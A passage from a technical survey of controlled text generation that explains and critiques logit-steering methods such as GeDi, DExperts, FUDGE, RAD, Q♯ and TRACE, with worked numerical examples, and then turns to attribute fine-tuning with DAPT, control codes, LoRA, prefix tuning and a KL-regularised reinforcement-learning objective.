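Because the product in the formula runs over the whole partial text, the controller can hardly distinguish between some candidate tokens in longer texts. For example, if the text so far favours the positive class by 99 to 1, the class probability is 0.999 for "delicious" and still 0.96 for "cold". Krause and colleagues therefore raise each likelihood to the power $k/t$, where $t$ is the number of tokens so far and $k$ is a scale learned in training. They report that this works better for texts of varying length. The scaling keeps the class probabilities away from 0 and 1, but it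 also shrinks the influence of each new token. That may be one reason why the recommended $\omega$ is as high as 30, the value Liu and colleagues used when they tested GeDi.

Models trained only to predict text also tend to classify less well than models trained to classify. Krause and colleagues therefore combine the usual training objective with a second one that rewards the model for identifying each text's class through Bayes' rule. On four news topics, this raised the share of output that a classifier judged on topic from 61 to 74 percent. The benefit was less clear for sentiment, since human raters found text steered to be positive slightly more positive without the second objective.

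### An expert and an anti-expert

Liu and colleagues' DExperts uses a separate small model for each class and leaves out Bayes' rule. The expert and anti-expert are copies of GPT-2, fine-tuned on text with the wanted and the unwanted attribute. At each step, they and the base model read the same partial text. DExperts cuts the tail of the base model's distribution, then computes

$$\tilde P = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

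where $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ is the control strength.

The table applies this to "The soup was", with invented logits for the expert and anti-expert.

| Next token | Base logit | Expert | Anti-expert | Difference | Unsteered probability | With α = 1 | With α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
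| cold | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| salty | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

For α = 1, the new logits are 2.5, 2.2 and −0.1. "Cold" loses probability even though its difference is slightly positive, because "delicious" gains much more. The odds of "delicious" against "salty" are about 0.6 to 1 without steering, 13 to 1 with α = 1, and about 300 to 1 with α = 2. Each unit of α multiplies those odds by $e^{3.1}$, or about 22.

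The cut comes first because two small models can differ greatly by chance on tokens to which both assign low probability. Without it, a large enough α could raise the probability of a nonsensical token in the tail enough for it to be chosen.

GeDi and DExperts both use the ratio $\rho$ of a token's probability under the wanted class to its probability under the unwanted one. DExperts multiplies the base probability by $\rho^{\alpha}$. In GeDi, if the partial text is neutral and the classes start out equally likely, the class probability is $\rho/(1+\rho)$, which is one half for a neutral token ($\rho = 1$) and can't exceed 1. With ω at 1, GeDi can therefore at most double a wanted token's odds against a neutral one, but can reduce an unwanted token's odds almost to nothing. DExperts can raise odds as strongly as it lowers them. Liu and colleagues consider combining the models directly more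 effective than first estimating a class probability, and their test results, covered later, favoured DExperts.

All these methods need the controller and the base model to share a vocabulary, since they combine scores token by token. A team that switches to a base model with a different vocabulary has to rebuild the table or retrain the small models from a suitable starting point.

### Why subtraction removes the film reviews

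Subtracting one model trained on film reviews from another cancels much of the film language, as the sentiment results above suggested. Krause and colleagues illustrate this with the word "cinematic". As a simplification, each small model's logits can be split into a part for general English, $e$, a part for film reviews, $f$, and a part for sentiment:

$$z^+ = e + f + q^+, \qquad z^- = e + f + q^-, \qquad z^+ - z^- = q^+ - q^-$$

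If the film part adds 3 to the logit of "cinematic" in both the expert and the anti-expert, adding the expert's logits alone would multiply that word's odds by about 20. Subtracting the anti-expert's logits removes the increase. The subtraction also cancels the general English in both models, so the base model supplies the grammar and the subject. This is probably why the experts can be small. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large about as well with copies of GPT-2 Small as with copies of GPT-2 Large.

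Krause and colleagues tested the cancellation directly with small models trained on film reviews. They used the models to continue 50 openings of book chapters, first on their own and then by steering GPT-2 XL. Raters thought that 55 to 65 percent of the small models' own continuations resembled film reviews. With the steered GPT-2 XL, the figure was 2 to 16 percent, compared with 3 percent without steering, and the steered text still had the intended tone. Some film language survived in the 16 percent case, which used negative steering by a model trained without the classification objective.

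The film vocabulary cancels out completely only when it is equally common in both classes. If reviewers complain about the plot more often than they praise it, "plot" counts as a negative word whatever the text is about. Shared vocabulary cancels out in a table of token scores under the same condition. In An and colleagues' toxicity table, "government", "company", "officials" and "percent" are among the fifty least toxic tokens, presumably because much of the non-toxic text is news. Using this table to steer away from toxicity would also steer the output towards news reports.

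### What a table leaves out

The token with the highest toxicity score in that table is "you", and "her" ranks sixth. People use "you" in insults, but also in polite replies to customers. The table gives "her" the same score in "he grabbed her" and "he returned her umbrella", and "kill" the same score whether the object is a person or an engine.

Negation causes a similar problem. After "The soup was not", a table for positive sentiment still boosts "delicious", which makes the review negative. An expert and anti-expert can lower the logit of "delicious" instead, because "not delicious" is more common in bad reviews than in good ones. If the small models have learned this, the anti-expert gives "delicious" a higher logit after "not" than the expert does, so the correction is negative.

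An early test on GPT-2 suggests that most of the toxicity in its output didn't depend on a fixed set of offensive words. *RealToxicityPrompts* tested a blocklist that stops the model from generating a set of swearwords and slurs. With the blocklist, the share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell only from 48 to 43 percent. A table of learned token weights lowered it to 39 percent, and DAPT, which fine-tunes the model on non-toxic text, lowered it to 23 percent.

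Reading level depends more on individual words, and SWAI controlled it much better than GeDi and DExperts did in An and colleagues' comparison. However, their accuracy figures imply that the judge assigned every DExperts text to the same reading level, so the expert pair was probably not working as intended. SWAI's texts can also match the target reading level but contain factual errors. One elementary text about the Amazon uses suitably short words and plain sentences, but its statement that "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa" wrongly implies that the Amazon is in Africa.

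Steering with small language models can change the facts in a sentence as well as its sentiment. Liu and colleagues used their sentiment models to steer a base model that rewrites sentences. The base model reads the original sentence, but the expert and anti-expert read only the new version as it is generated, so their steering doesn't account for whether the meaning is kept. Positive steering turned a complaint about rude staff at a restaurant with great food into "A very nice restaurant". Negative steering turned a sentence about cats playing with yarn into one about cats playing with "rotten cereal".

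### Adding a little context with n-grams

A table can take some context into account if it counts sequences instead of single tokens. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, so a table of 3-grams records how often each token follows each pair of tokens. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, counted runs of one, two and three tokens in an English translation of *Don Quixote*, in 200,000 news headlines and in 200,000 abstracts of scientific papers. The aim was to make TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, write in each style. The method changes the logits as follows:

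$$z'(v) = z(v) + \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{3} w_n \log P_n(v \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

The control strength $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_n$ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the longest sequences count most.

Across 20 prompts, the only setting that helped was *Don Quixote* with $\lambda$ at 0.1. Ahmed measured style by the n-gram model's perplexity on the output, which fell by 25 percent at this setting. TinyLlama's perplexity on the output also fell, from 43 to 21. For headlines and abstracts, every setting made the style worse. At the highest strengths, TinyLlama's average perplexity on the headline-steered text exceeded 25,000. Some *Don Quixote* outputs repeated themselves, including a film script in which one character says "You're welcome" line after line. Prompting and fine-tuning both gave better results.

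Ahmed attributes the collapse to the n-gram table's short context of at most two preceding tokens. TinyLlama uses the whole text, so a strong n-gram correction overrides what the rest of the text requires. That is plausible, but the formula as printed has a more basic fault, because it lowers the logits of tokens typical of the corpus relative to those of tokens that don't occur there. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the method changes only the logits of tokens that the table lists for the current context. With $\lambda$ at 1, the 3-gram term subtracts 0.4 from the logit of a token that follows the last two tokens half the time, 4.1 from one that follows them once in a thousand times, and nothing from one that never follows them in the corpus.

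Consistent with this explanation, the share of generated tokens that were among the headlines' 5,000 most common fell from 83 to 45 percent as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.9. SWAI and DExperts avoid the fault because they compare two kinds of text, so a typical token receives a positive correction, and because they change only the scores of likely candidates. Ahmed's method does neither, so its failure is little evidence about how well SWAI and DExperts work.

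Outliers can also distort the averages. Ahmed prints sample texts for *Don Quixote* at six strengths, and TinyLlama's perplexity on them stays between 1 and 3, while the average over all prompts rises above 2,400. A few outputs must account for nearly all of that average. With only 20 prompts, the improvement at 0.1 could also come from one or two of them.

N-grams have worked for a narrower task. In *Transferring Extreme Subword Style Using Ngram Model-Based Logit Scaling*, Messner and Lippincott (2025) used them to make a Mistral model write in the dialect spelling of literary characters, such as "hopin'" for "hoping". In the output they examined, pronouns and conjunctions stayed in place and names still fitted the story. Weaker settings gave milder dialect, and the best settings varied by style. Spelling suits n-grams because an unusual spelling usually spans only a few tokens, and the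 first ones largely determine the rest, whereas the rudeness or kindness of a sentence often depends on words much further back.

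## Steering with a model that scores unfinished text

GeDi and DExperts evaluate a candidate token by comparing its probability under two classes of text. Another kind of controller directly estimates from an unfinished text how likely the finished text is to have the attribute. This auxiliary model, or scorer, can be an ordinary classifier, as long as its training prepares it for texts that stop mid-sentence.

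### The exact rule for one token

Write $x_{<t}$ for the partial text, $x_t$ for a candidate next token and $a$ for the attribute. There are two ways to work out the probability that $x_t$ comes next and the finished text has the attribute. One starts from the token, the other from the attribute:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,P(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t) = P(a \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a)$$

Dividing both sides by $P(a \mid x_{<t})$ gives the steering rule behind the earlier soup example:

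$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,P(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t)}{P(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

The base model supplies $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so rescaling the products to sum to one accounts for it. The remaining term, $P(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t)$, is hard to estimate because it depends on how an unfinished text will end.

Suppose only two tokens can come next, with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The finished text has the attribute 20 percent of the time after the first token and 70 percent of the time after the second. Multiplying each token's base probability by its chance of leading to the attribute gives 0.12 and 0.28. These add up to 0.40, the chance of the attribute if the base model carries on unsteered. Dividing each product by 0.40 gives steered probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

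If the scorer is exact, applying the rule at every token samples from exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for whole texts. Each step multiplies the base probability by the new estimate divided by the old one, and the intermediate estimates cancel. For example, if the estimates are 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 1, the ratios 0.70/0.40, 0.90/0.70 and 1/0.90 multiply to 1/0.40. With an inexact scorer, the products of base probability and new estimate, summed over all possible next tokens, no longer equal the previous estimate, so rescaling leaves an error. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the same identity for rewards and notes that an arbitrary scorer need not satisfy it.

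### Why an exponent changes the target

Yang and Klein (2021) apply Bayes' rule unchanged in *FUDGE*. They note that a multiplier on the classifier's output would strengthen the steering, but they leave it out because it departs from the rule.

In the two-token example, squaring the chances, as GeDi does with $\omega$ at 2, gives products of 0.024 and 0.196, and steered probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. The matching whole-text distribution weights each text by P(text) × P(attribute | text)². If finished texts are judged only yes or no, P(attribute | text) is 1 or 0, and squaring it changes nothing. Texts drawn from that distribution therefore still start with the second token 70 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent under GeDi's steering.

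If the scorer's predictions were exact, every steered text would have the attribute with or without the exponent, and the exponent would only make the texts less varied. A real scorer's predictions are imperfect, so a higher exponent can still add control, but the target distribution is no longer the one that the same exponent would give for whole texts.

The general reason is that the average of a power differs from the power of an average. For any reweighting of whole texts to be exact, the score of a partial text must be the average weight of its possible endings under the base model (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*). After the first token in the example, the average of the squared verdicts is 0.2, but applying the exponent at each step gives 0.2 squared, or 0.04.

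### One label for every beginning

A classifier that works on complete texts may score unfinished ones poorly. *GenARM* (2024) states that reward models built for complete responses are inaccurate on incomplete ones, and that the alternative, finishing the text separately for each candidate token, takes a lot of computation.

Dathathri and colleagues' PPLM (2019), the activation-editing method described earlier, was the forerunner of these methods. At each token, it shifted GPT-2's stored states 3 to 10 times along the classifier's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, before GPT-2 computed new logits. These shifts alone produced unrealistic text, so PPLM also penalised divergence from the original probabilities and mixed them back in before sampling. Yang and Klein observe that PPLM optimises the attribute for the text up to and including the next token, rather than for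 the finished text.

FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) trains a classifier to predict a finished text's label from its beginning, and needs only the logits from the base model. A labelled text of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ training examples, one for each beginning, all with the whole text's label. A negative review that starts "The soup was cold and greasy" produces the examples "The", "The soup", "The soup was" and so on, all labelled negative.

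Some of these labels make no sense on their own, since nothing about "The soup" is negative. But if 60 percent of the training reviews that begin with "The soup" are positive, the classifier minimises its loss by predicting 0.6, which is the probability the steering rule uses. Longer beginnings are often unique, so the classifier has to generalise from similar beginnings.

The 0.6 reflects how reviewers finish a text that starts with "The soup", but the rule requires a figure based on how the base model would finish it. In two of their three tasks, Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch by training on 10 million texts written by GPT-2 Medium. A program could label these texts because the requirements concerned metre, rhyme, sentence endings and the appearance of particular words. For formality, the third task, they had no such program and used an existing dataset with formality labels.

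One task was to complete a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhyme with the first and end a sentence. Three small classifiers each predicted one requirement, and FUDGE added the logarithms of their predictions to the logits, which treats the requirements as roughly independent. FUDGE succeeded on 44 percent of couplets. GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on similar data succeeded on 21 percent, while PPLM and the unsteered model never did. FUDGE raised perplexity from 44 to 71.

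In one example, FUDGE had to end a ten-syllable line with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, it wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme would fall on the tenth syllable. A table of word scores would give "pretty" no advantage at that point.

Looking ahead also helped with topics such as space or politics. Human raters found 74 percent of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45 percent of PPLM's, at similar fluency. A simpler controller that added a constant to the logits of topic words reached 49 percent, but it tended to repeat those words. Raters scored its fluency at 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE.

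The effect on formality was much smaller. When FUDGE steered a Spanish-to-English translation model, the average formality score from a classifier rose only from 0.45 to 0.51, although the translations moved slightly closer to the human references. Many of the changes only corrected punctuation or capitalization. Without a strength setting, a scorer that gives similar scores to all candidates has little effect on the output.

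### How RAD weights the beginnings

Deng and Raffel's RAD (2023) uses a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 Small as its scorer. For a text with $l$ tokens and a label $\hat r$ between 0 and 1, it minimises

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t-\hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

where $r_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens. The factor $t$ gives longer beginnings more weight. In a 20-token comment, the last ten beginnings carry 74 percent of the total. That makes sense, because a single opening word says little about whether a comment will turn out to be toxic.

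When texts of different lengths share a beginning, the formula gives the shorter text more influence on the prediction for that beginning. A five-token beginning has a weight of 5/55 when it comes from a 10-token text and 5/210 when it comes from a 20-token text, so the shorter text counts almost four times as much. If short comments in the data are more often toxic than long ones, the scorer will overestimate the risk of toxicity.

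During generation, RAD takes the $k$ tokens with the highest logits, appends each in turn to the partial text and scores the results. It then computes

$$\text{softmax}(z+\beta\rho)$$

where $z$ holds the candidates' logits, $\rho$ their scores and $\beta$ the control strength. RAD adds the score itself, whereas Bayes' rule calls for its logarithm, so the steering depends on differences between scores, not on their ratios. With $\beta$ at 10, scores of 0.2 and 0.7 change the odds between two tokens by a factor of about 148, while Bayes' rule would change them by 3.5. Scores of 0.01 and 0.06 change the odds by only 1.6, although the second token is six times as likely to lead to the attribute. RAD therefore steers weakly at points where every candidate has a low score.

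The scorer processes text only from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change its calculations for earlier tokens, and RAD can store and reuse them. With 20 candidates at each of 20 steps, the scorer processes 400 tokens after the prompt, instead of the 4,200 it would process if it started the continuation over for every candidate.

### One pass per candidate or one for all

Even with stored calculations, RAD runs its scorer once for every candidate. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, asked whether it needs to. They picture the scorer's job as filling in a huge matrix with a row for each partial text, a column for each possible next token and a score in each cell. This is a tiny invented piece of one for positive sentiment:

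| Partial text | delicious | cold | rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was | 0.9 | ? | ? |
| The gazpacho was | ? | 0.8 | ? |
| Our waiter was | ? | ? | 0.1 |

The labelled texts fill very few cells, because most partial texts occur only once in the data and so have only one next token. If several texts share the same partial text and next token, that cell holds the weighted average of their labels. The scorer estimates the values of the empty cells.

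The scorer needs to be only as complex as the matrix's rank requires. The rank is the smallest number of lists of token scores that can be mixed to build every row. The filled cells above are consistent with a rank of 1, in which every row is the same list (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), but this would also make "cold" a promising word after "The soup was". A simple matrix can easily fit sparse labels, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the guesses in the empty cells are sensible.

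Troshin and colleagues call the original scorer RAD-V and their faster one RAD-Q. RAD-V reads each candidate as part of the text, so it can in principle represent a matrix of very high rank. RAD-Q reads only the partial text $x$, in a single pass, and then scores every possible next token $v$ at once:

$$\hat r(v \mid x) = h(x)\cdot w + h(x)\cdot W e(v)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the scorer's hidden state, $e(v)$ is a fixed vector representing the token $v$, and $w$ and $W$ are learned weights. The first term scores the partial text, and the second estimates how much the token would change that score. The rank can't exceed the dimension of $h(x)$, which is under 800 for GPT-2 Small, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

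Troshin and colleagues calculated complete rows of RAD-V's matrix for randomly chosen partial texts. Although RAD-V can exceed RAD-Q's rank limit, the rank was usually below that limit for both toxicity and sentiment. Fitting the training data also needed only a low rank, but the complete rows are better evidence because they include cells with no label in that data.

Experiments with generated text gave similar results. When steering GPT-2 Large, a RAD-Q trained to imitate RAD-V's scores achieved about the same trade-off between control and fluency as RAD-V, and a slightly better one on sentiment. It also performed about as well as RAD-V when detoxifying the output of Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. A RAD-Q trained directly on the labels was slightly worse. Troshin and colleagues suggest this is because the same short beginning appears with conflicting labels in the raw data,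 whereas RAD-V has already averaged those labels into one score.

RAD-Q's training also includes a step that improved fluency by discouraging arbitrary predictions in the empty cells. At each position, it picks a random token and pushes that token's second term towards zero. A token with no relevant training data then gets the partial text's own score, so the steering neither favours nor discourages it.

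Low rank wouldn't be enough for every attribute. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows only some pairs of first name and surname. Each first name then needs its own list of acceptable surnames, and with more names than $h(x)$ has numbers, RAD-Q can't learn the rule exactly. Reading each candidate separately may also help in mathematics. In *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a scorer that did so beat one that scored all candidates at once by about one percentage point on two sets of problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the extra computation per candidate, not to rank.

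### Learning from the base model's own endings

A scorer can learn how the base model would finish a text by training on the base model's own output, since labelled texts show only how their writers finished them. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train the scorer to predict a value function, which is the average reward of the finished response if the base model continues from a given partial text. Human labels are still necessary for attributes such as helpfulness, but they are used to train a reward model, which then scores as many generated responses as the scorer's training needs.

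One version, CD-FUDGE, samples responses from the base model and labels every beginning of a response with that response's final reward, much as FUDGE does with labels. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training leads to the same solution as training on the true value function. The other, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a partial text is the average of the values after each next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the two-token example, CD-Q would train the scorer to give the partial text 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40, while CD-FUDGE would train it on a 0 or a 1, depending on how one sampled text ended.

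CD-Q can also learn from texts that the base model didn't write, as long as the base model can supply the probabilities. In a test on response length, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than CD-FUDGE's.

Controlled Decoding multiplies each candidate token's base probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the scorer's estimate for the text with that token added and $\lambda$ is the control strength. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still uses this value-based reweighting and, like RAD, scores only the most likely candidates. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is narrower than the objective for whole texts, and Zhou and colleagues show how much the two can differ.

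In their example, one token always leads to a reward of 0.1. Another leads to a reward of 1 in 5 percent of cases and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.05. Controlled Decoding compares these averages, so stronger steering makes it pick the first token more often, and its reward approaches 0.1. The whole-text target instead uses the average of $e^{\lambda \times \text{reward}}$. With $\lambda$ at 10, that is 2.7 for the first token and about 1,100 for the second. Strong steering should therefore choose the second token and continue with text that earns a reward of 1.

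Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, avoids the problem by predicting the whole distribution of final rewards. If the reward is always 0 or 1, Q♯ needs only the probability $p$ of a 1, and the exact factor for a token is $p\,e^{\lambda}+(1-p)$. A $\lambda$ of zero leaves the base model unchanged, and as $\lambda$ grows the result approaches Bayes' rule. In the two-token example, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 without steering and 0.3 and 0.7 with full steering. Setting $e^{\lambda}$ to 10 gives 0.37 and 0.63. The same trained scorer works for every strength because $p$ doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

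Q♯ and Controlled Decoding each raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on a set of school mathematics problems from 69 percent to about 78 percent. Q♯ changed the model's output distribution less, with a KL divergence from the original of 2.65, compared with 6.39 for Controlled Decoding. Because steering leads to beginnings that the base model seldom writes, Zhou and colleagues also retrained the scorer on texts that the steered model had begun and the base model had finished. This added about a percentage point of accuracy. They didn't test attributes such as politeness, where graded judgements would call for a full distribution of scores.

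Training a reward model on partial texts doesn't guarantee that it steers towards a single distribution over whole texts either. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model steers towards a ratio of two of these distributions, and that a method equivalent to steering towards just one is intractable.

Mudgal and colleagues' results on helpfulness and harmlessness suggest that noise in the scorer may be a bigger obstacle than the formula. Steering a small version of Google's PaLM 2 token by token brought little improvement. It worked much better to draw several continuations, each some tens of tokens long, keep the one the same scorer rated highest, and repeat. This method doesn't change the logits, so it isn't logit-level steering. Longer continuations generally gave better results, as one would expect if the scorers can rank whole phrases but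 not single words. On finished responses, the scorers agreed with human preferences 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model used to train them. A scorer trained with one PaLM 2 model could still guide larger ones well without retraining.

### How small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues analyse what happens when a scorer is slightly wrong at every step. In their example, a base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and the steering has to keep out every c. If the scorer overrates by 10 percent any text that ends in a, the output still never contains a c, but each letter is an a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Nobody would notice this over ten letters, but a text of 1,000 letters has about 524 a's on average, while correct samples have 500, give or take about 16.

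If a token's effect appears in the score only after the following token, the scorer gives all the current candidates the same score, and the steering does nothing. Scorers for tone or toxicity may have this delay wherever a sentence's meaning becomes clear only at its end.

Rohatgi and colleagues address this by letting the method delete tokens. At each step it either adds a token or removes the last one, with odds that depend on the scores. Removal becomes more likely if the possible next tokens score worse than the current text's score suggested. This provably prevents the errors from adding up if the judge of finished texts is exact and the scorer is never off by more than a fixed factor. But the number of steps grows at least as fast as the square of the text's length. The experiments used requirements that a program can check, such as matching brackets, so the benefit for attributes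 like politeness is unknown.

### Replacing the base model's future with a simpler one

Weng and colleagues' TRACE (2025) computes the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute, instead of training a scorer to guess the ending. The calculation covers all possible endings and is exact for a simpler model that imitates the base model. This is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and produces a token in each. Its predictions of future tokens depend only on the current state, not on the words that led there.

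The attribute classifier has to be just as simple. It gives each token $x_i$ a weight $w(x_i)$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to get the probability that the whole text has the attribute. TRACE can then work backwards from the end of the text:

$$E_t(z)=\sum_{z'}P(z' \mid z)\,\bar w(z')\,E_{t+1}(z'), \qquad E_n(z)=1$$

$E_t(z)$ is the expected product of the weights of the remaining $n-t$ tokens when the model is in state $z$ after $t$ tokens, and $\bar w(z')$ is the average weight of the tokens that state $z'$ produces. TRACE computes these values once and reuses them for every text.

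Suppose a model has two hidden states, called "calm" and "violent" here although real hidden states have no names. Their average weights for non-toxicity are 0.99 and 0.80, and the model stays in its current state 90 percent of the time. With two tokens left to write, the expected product of their weights is 0.93 from the calm state and 0.69 from the violent one. After "he grabbed", the word "his" might leave the model in the calm state with probability 0.9, and "her" with probability 0.5. Averaging the expected products over the two states gives "his" a score of 0.91 and "her" a score of 0.81, even if both words have a weight of 1.

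Imitating the base model takes millions of sampled texts, but it only has to be done once. For each new attribute, TRACE fits only the token weights, using scores from an existing classifier that may itself have been trained on human labels. Fitting takes about ten seconds even with tens of thousands of examples, and steering then adds about 10 percent to the time per token. For Google's Gemma 2B, imitation based on 1 million samples worked nearly as well as imitation based on 10 million, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.195 compared with 0.189.

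Weng and colleagues found that their classifier fits attributes such as toxicity clearly worse than a neural network. They argue that exact calculation more than makes up for this, because TRACE produced less toxic text than GeDi and FUDGE. But they took the GeDi and FUDGE scores from older papers, and the toxicity classifier used for scoring has changed over the years, so the comparison only weakly supports their argument.

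Multiplying fixed token weights also leaves the negation problem of word tables unsolved. Another consequence appeared when Weng and colleagues tested the method on 76 fictional and historical characters, fitting weights for each from about 300 questions and answers. Asked to define freedom as Thor, the steered model began with "Loki, the son of Odin" and went on to describe the Norse god of mischief. The vocabulary suits Thor, but the answer is about Loki and isn't in Thor's voice.

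## Fine-tuning a model towards an attribute

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights before generation, instead of adjusting its logits at every token as steering does. The simplest fine-tuning methods need only examples of text with the desired attribute, while others need scores or preference pairs.

### Further training on selected text

DAPT, which continues a model's original training on selected documents, needs only a yes or no for each one. Training minimises

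$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the sum runs over every token in the selected documents. If the labelled data consists of prompts with good responses, the loss usually counts only the tokens of the responses.

Suppose a selected review continues "The soup was" with "delicious", and the model assigns "delicious", "cold" and "salty" probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31. The loss falls fastest if the logit for "delicious" rises in proportion to 0.81 (one minus its probability) and the other two fall in proportion to 0.51 and 0.31. Changing the three logits by these amounts would raise the probability of "delicious" to 0.44. Real training takes much smaller steps and can only change the weights, which also produce the logits for every other text. Training on this review therefore also makes the model slightly more likely to praise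 the bread. Many of the side effects of fine-tuning occur because the same weights are used for all texts.

The loss gives every token equal weight. In a polite reply about a late parcel, "parcel" counts as much as "please", so the model learns the subject as well as the politeness. Text selected for an attribute also contains few examples of situations where the model goes wrong. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, removed the toxic texts from a training set and fine-tuned the first version of Llama 7B on the rest. They tested it with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of often subtly toxic statements about social groups. The share of toxic continuations fell only from 23.0 to 21.9 percent. They argue that the model hasn't learned to continue toxic prompts harmlessly because nothing in the filtered text resembles them.

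### Control codes

Fine-tuning with control codes, which are labels placed at the start of each training text, also uses the unwanted text. A user controls the output by starting the prompt with the wanted label. CTRL, the best-known example, has codes for up to 55 attributes. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes training such a large model as too expensive.

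The labels can also be ordinary sentences. In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used existing language-processing tools to identify the requirements each text meets. They wrote those requirements as an instruction before the text and fine-tuned a model on the instruction and text together. The model can then follow new kinds of requirement from examples in the prompt, without retraining.

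A code gives control only if the model's predictions depend on it, and training encourages this only where the code adds something to the preceding words. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives the exact amount. If $F$ is the code, $C$ the preceding text and $Y$ a continuation of $L$ tokens, ignoring the code costs a model

$$\frac{1}{L}\,I(Y;F \mid C)$$

per token in extra loss. The quantity $I(Y;F \mid C)$ measures how much the code reveals about the continuation to someone who has already read the preceding text. After "The soup was cold and greasy", a code for a negative review reveals very little, so a model can ignore it at almost no cost. This may be one reason why CTRL often failed to produce the requested sentiment in the tests described earlier. *Steerable by Design* splices texts together during training, which makes the preceding words a worse guide to what follows and the code a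 better one.

### Training a small addition

Changing all the weights produces a full copy of the model for each attribute. The developer can save resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them with the same loss. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, they contain a total of 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$, so that generation is as fast as before, or keep it separate and swap it for another attribute's adapter.

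Prefix tuning places trained vectors ahead of the text at every layer of the model. These vectors act like a prompt, but they don't correspond to words in any vocabulary.

Even a small addition to a model can learn more than the intended attribute. Ma and colleagues trained prefixes for GPT-2 Medium on film reviews of one sentiment. A topic classifier assigned up to 98 percent of the reviews to science and technology, presumably because its news categories include nothing closer to film. Text from the tuned model scored 91 out of 100 for science and technology but 72 for the intended sentiment. One continuation meant to be positive began "The last time I saw this film was as a kid". Ma and colleagues call this effect attribute transfer.

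Their remedy borrows the subtraction from logit-level steering. They train a second, general prefix on reviews of both sentiments, run the model once with each prefix and combine the logits:

$$z = \alpha\, z_{\text{specific}} - (\alpha-1)\, z_{\text{general}}$$

This raised the sentiment score to 80 but lowered the topic score only to about 85, so much of the film language remained. Running the model twice also increased the time per sample from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds. Subtracting the logits of plain GPT-2 instead gave a sentiment score of 68, worse than no subtraction. Plain GPT-2 isn't biased towards film language, so subtracting its logits probably exaggerates that language instead of cancelling it.

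### Learning from scores

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training texts and a scorer rates them. No one has to supply good examples, but the scorer must cope with anything the model writes. The usual objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

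Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$. The penalty keeps the model from always writing the top-scoring text, and Korbak and colleagues stress that it would be necessary even with a perfect reward.

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own texts, so the two terms combine into one:

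$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

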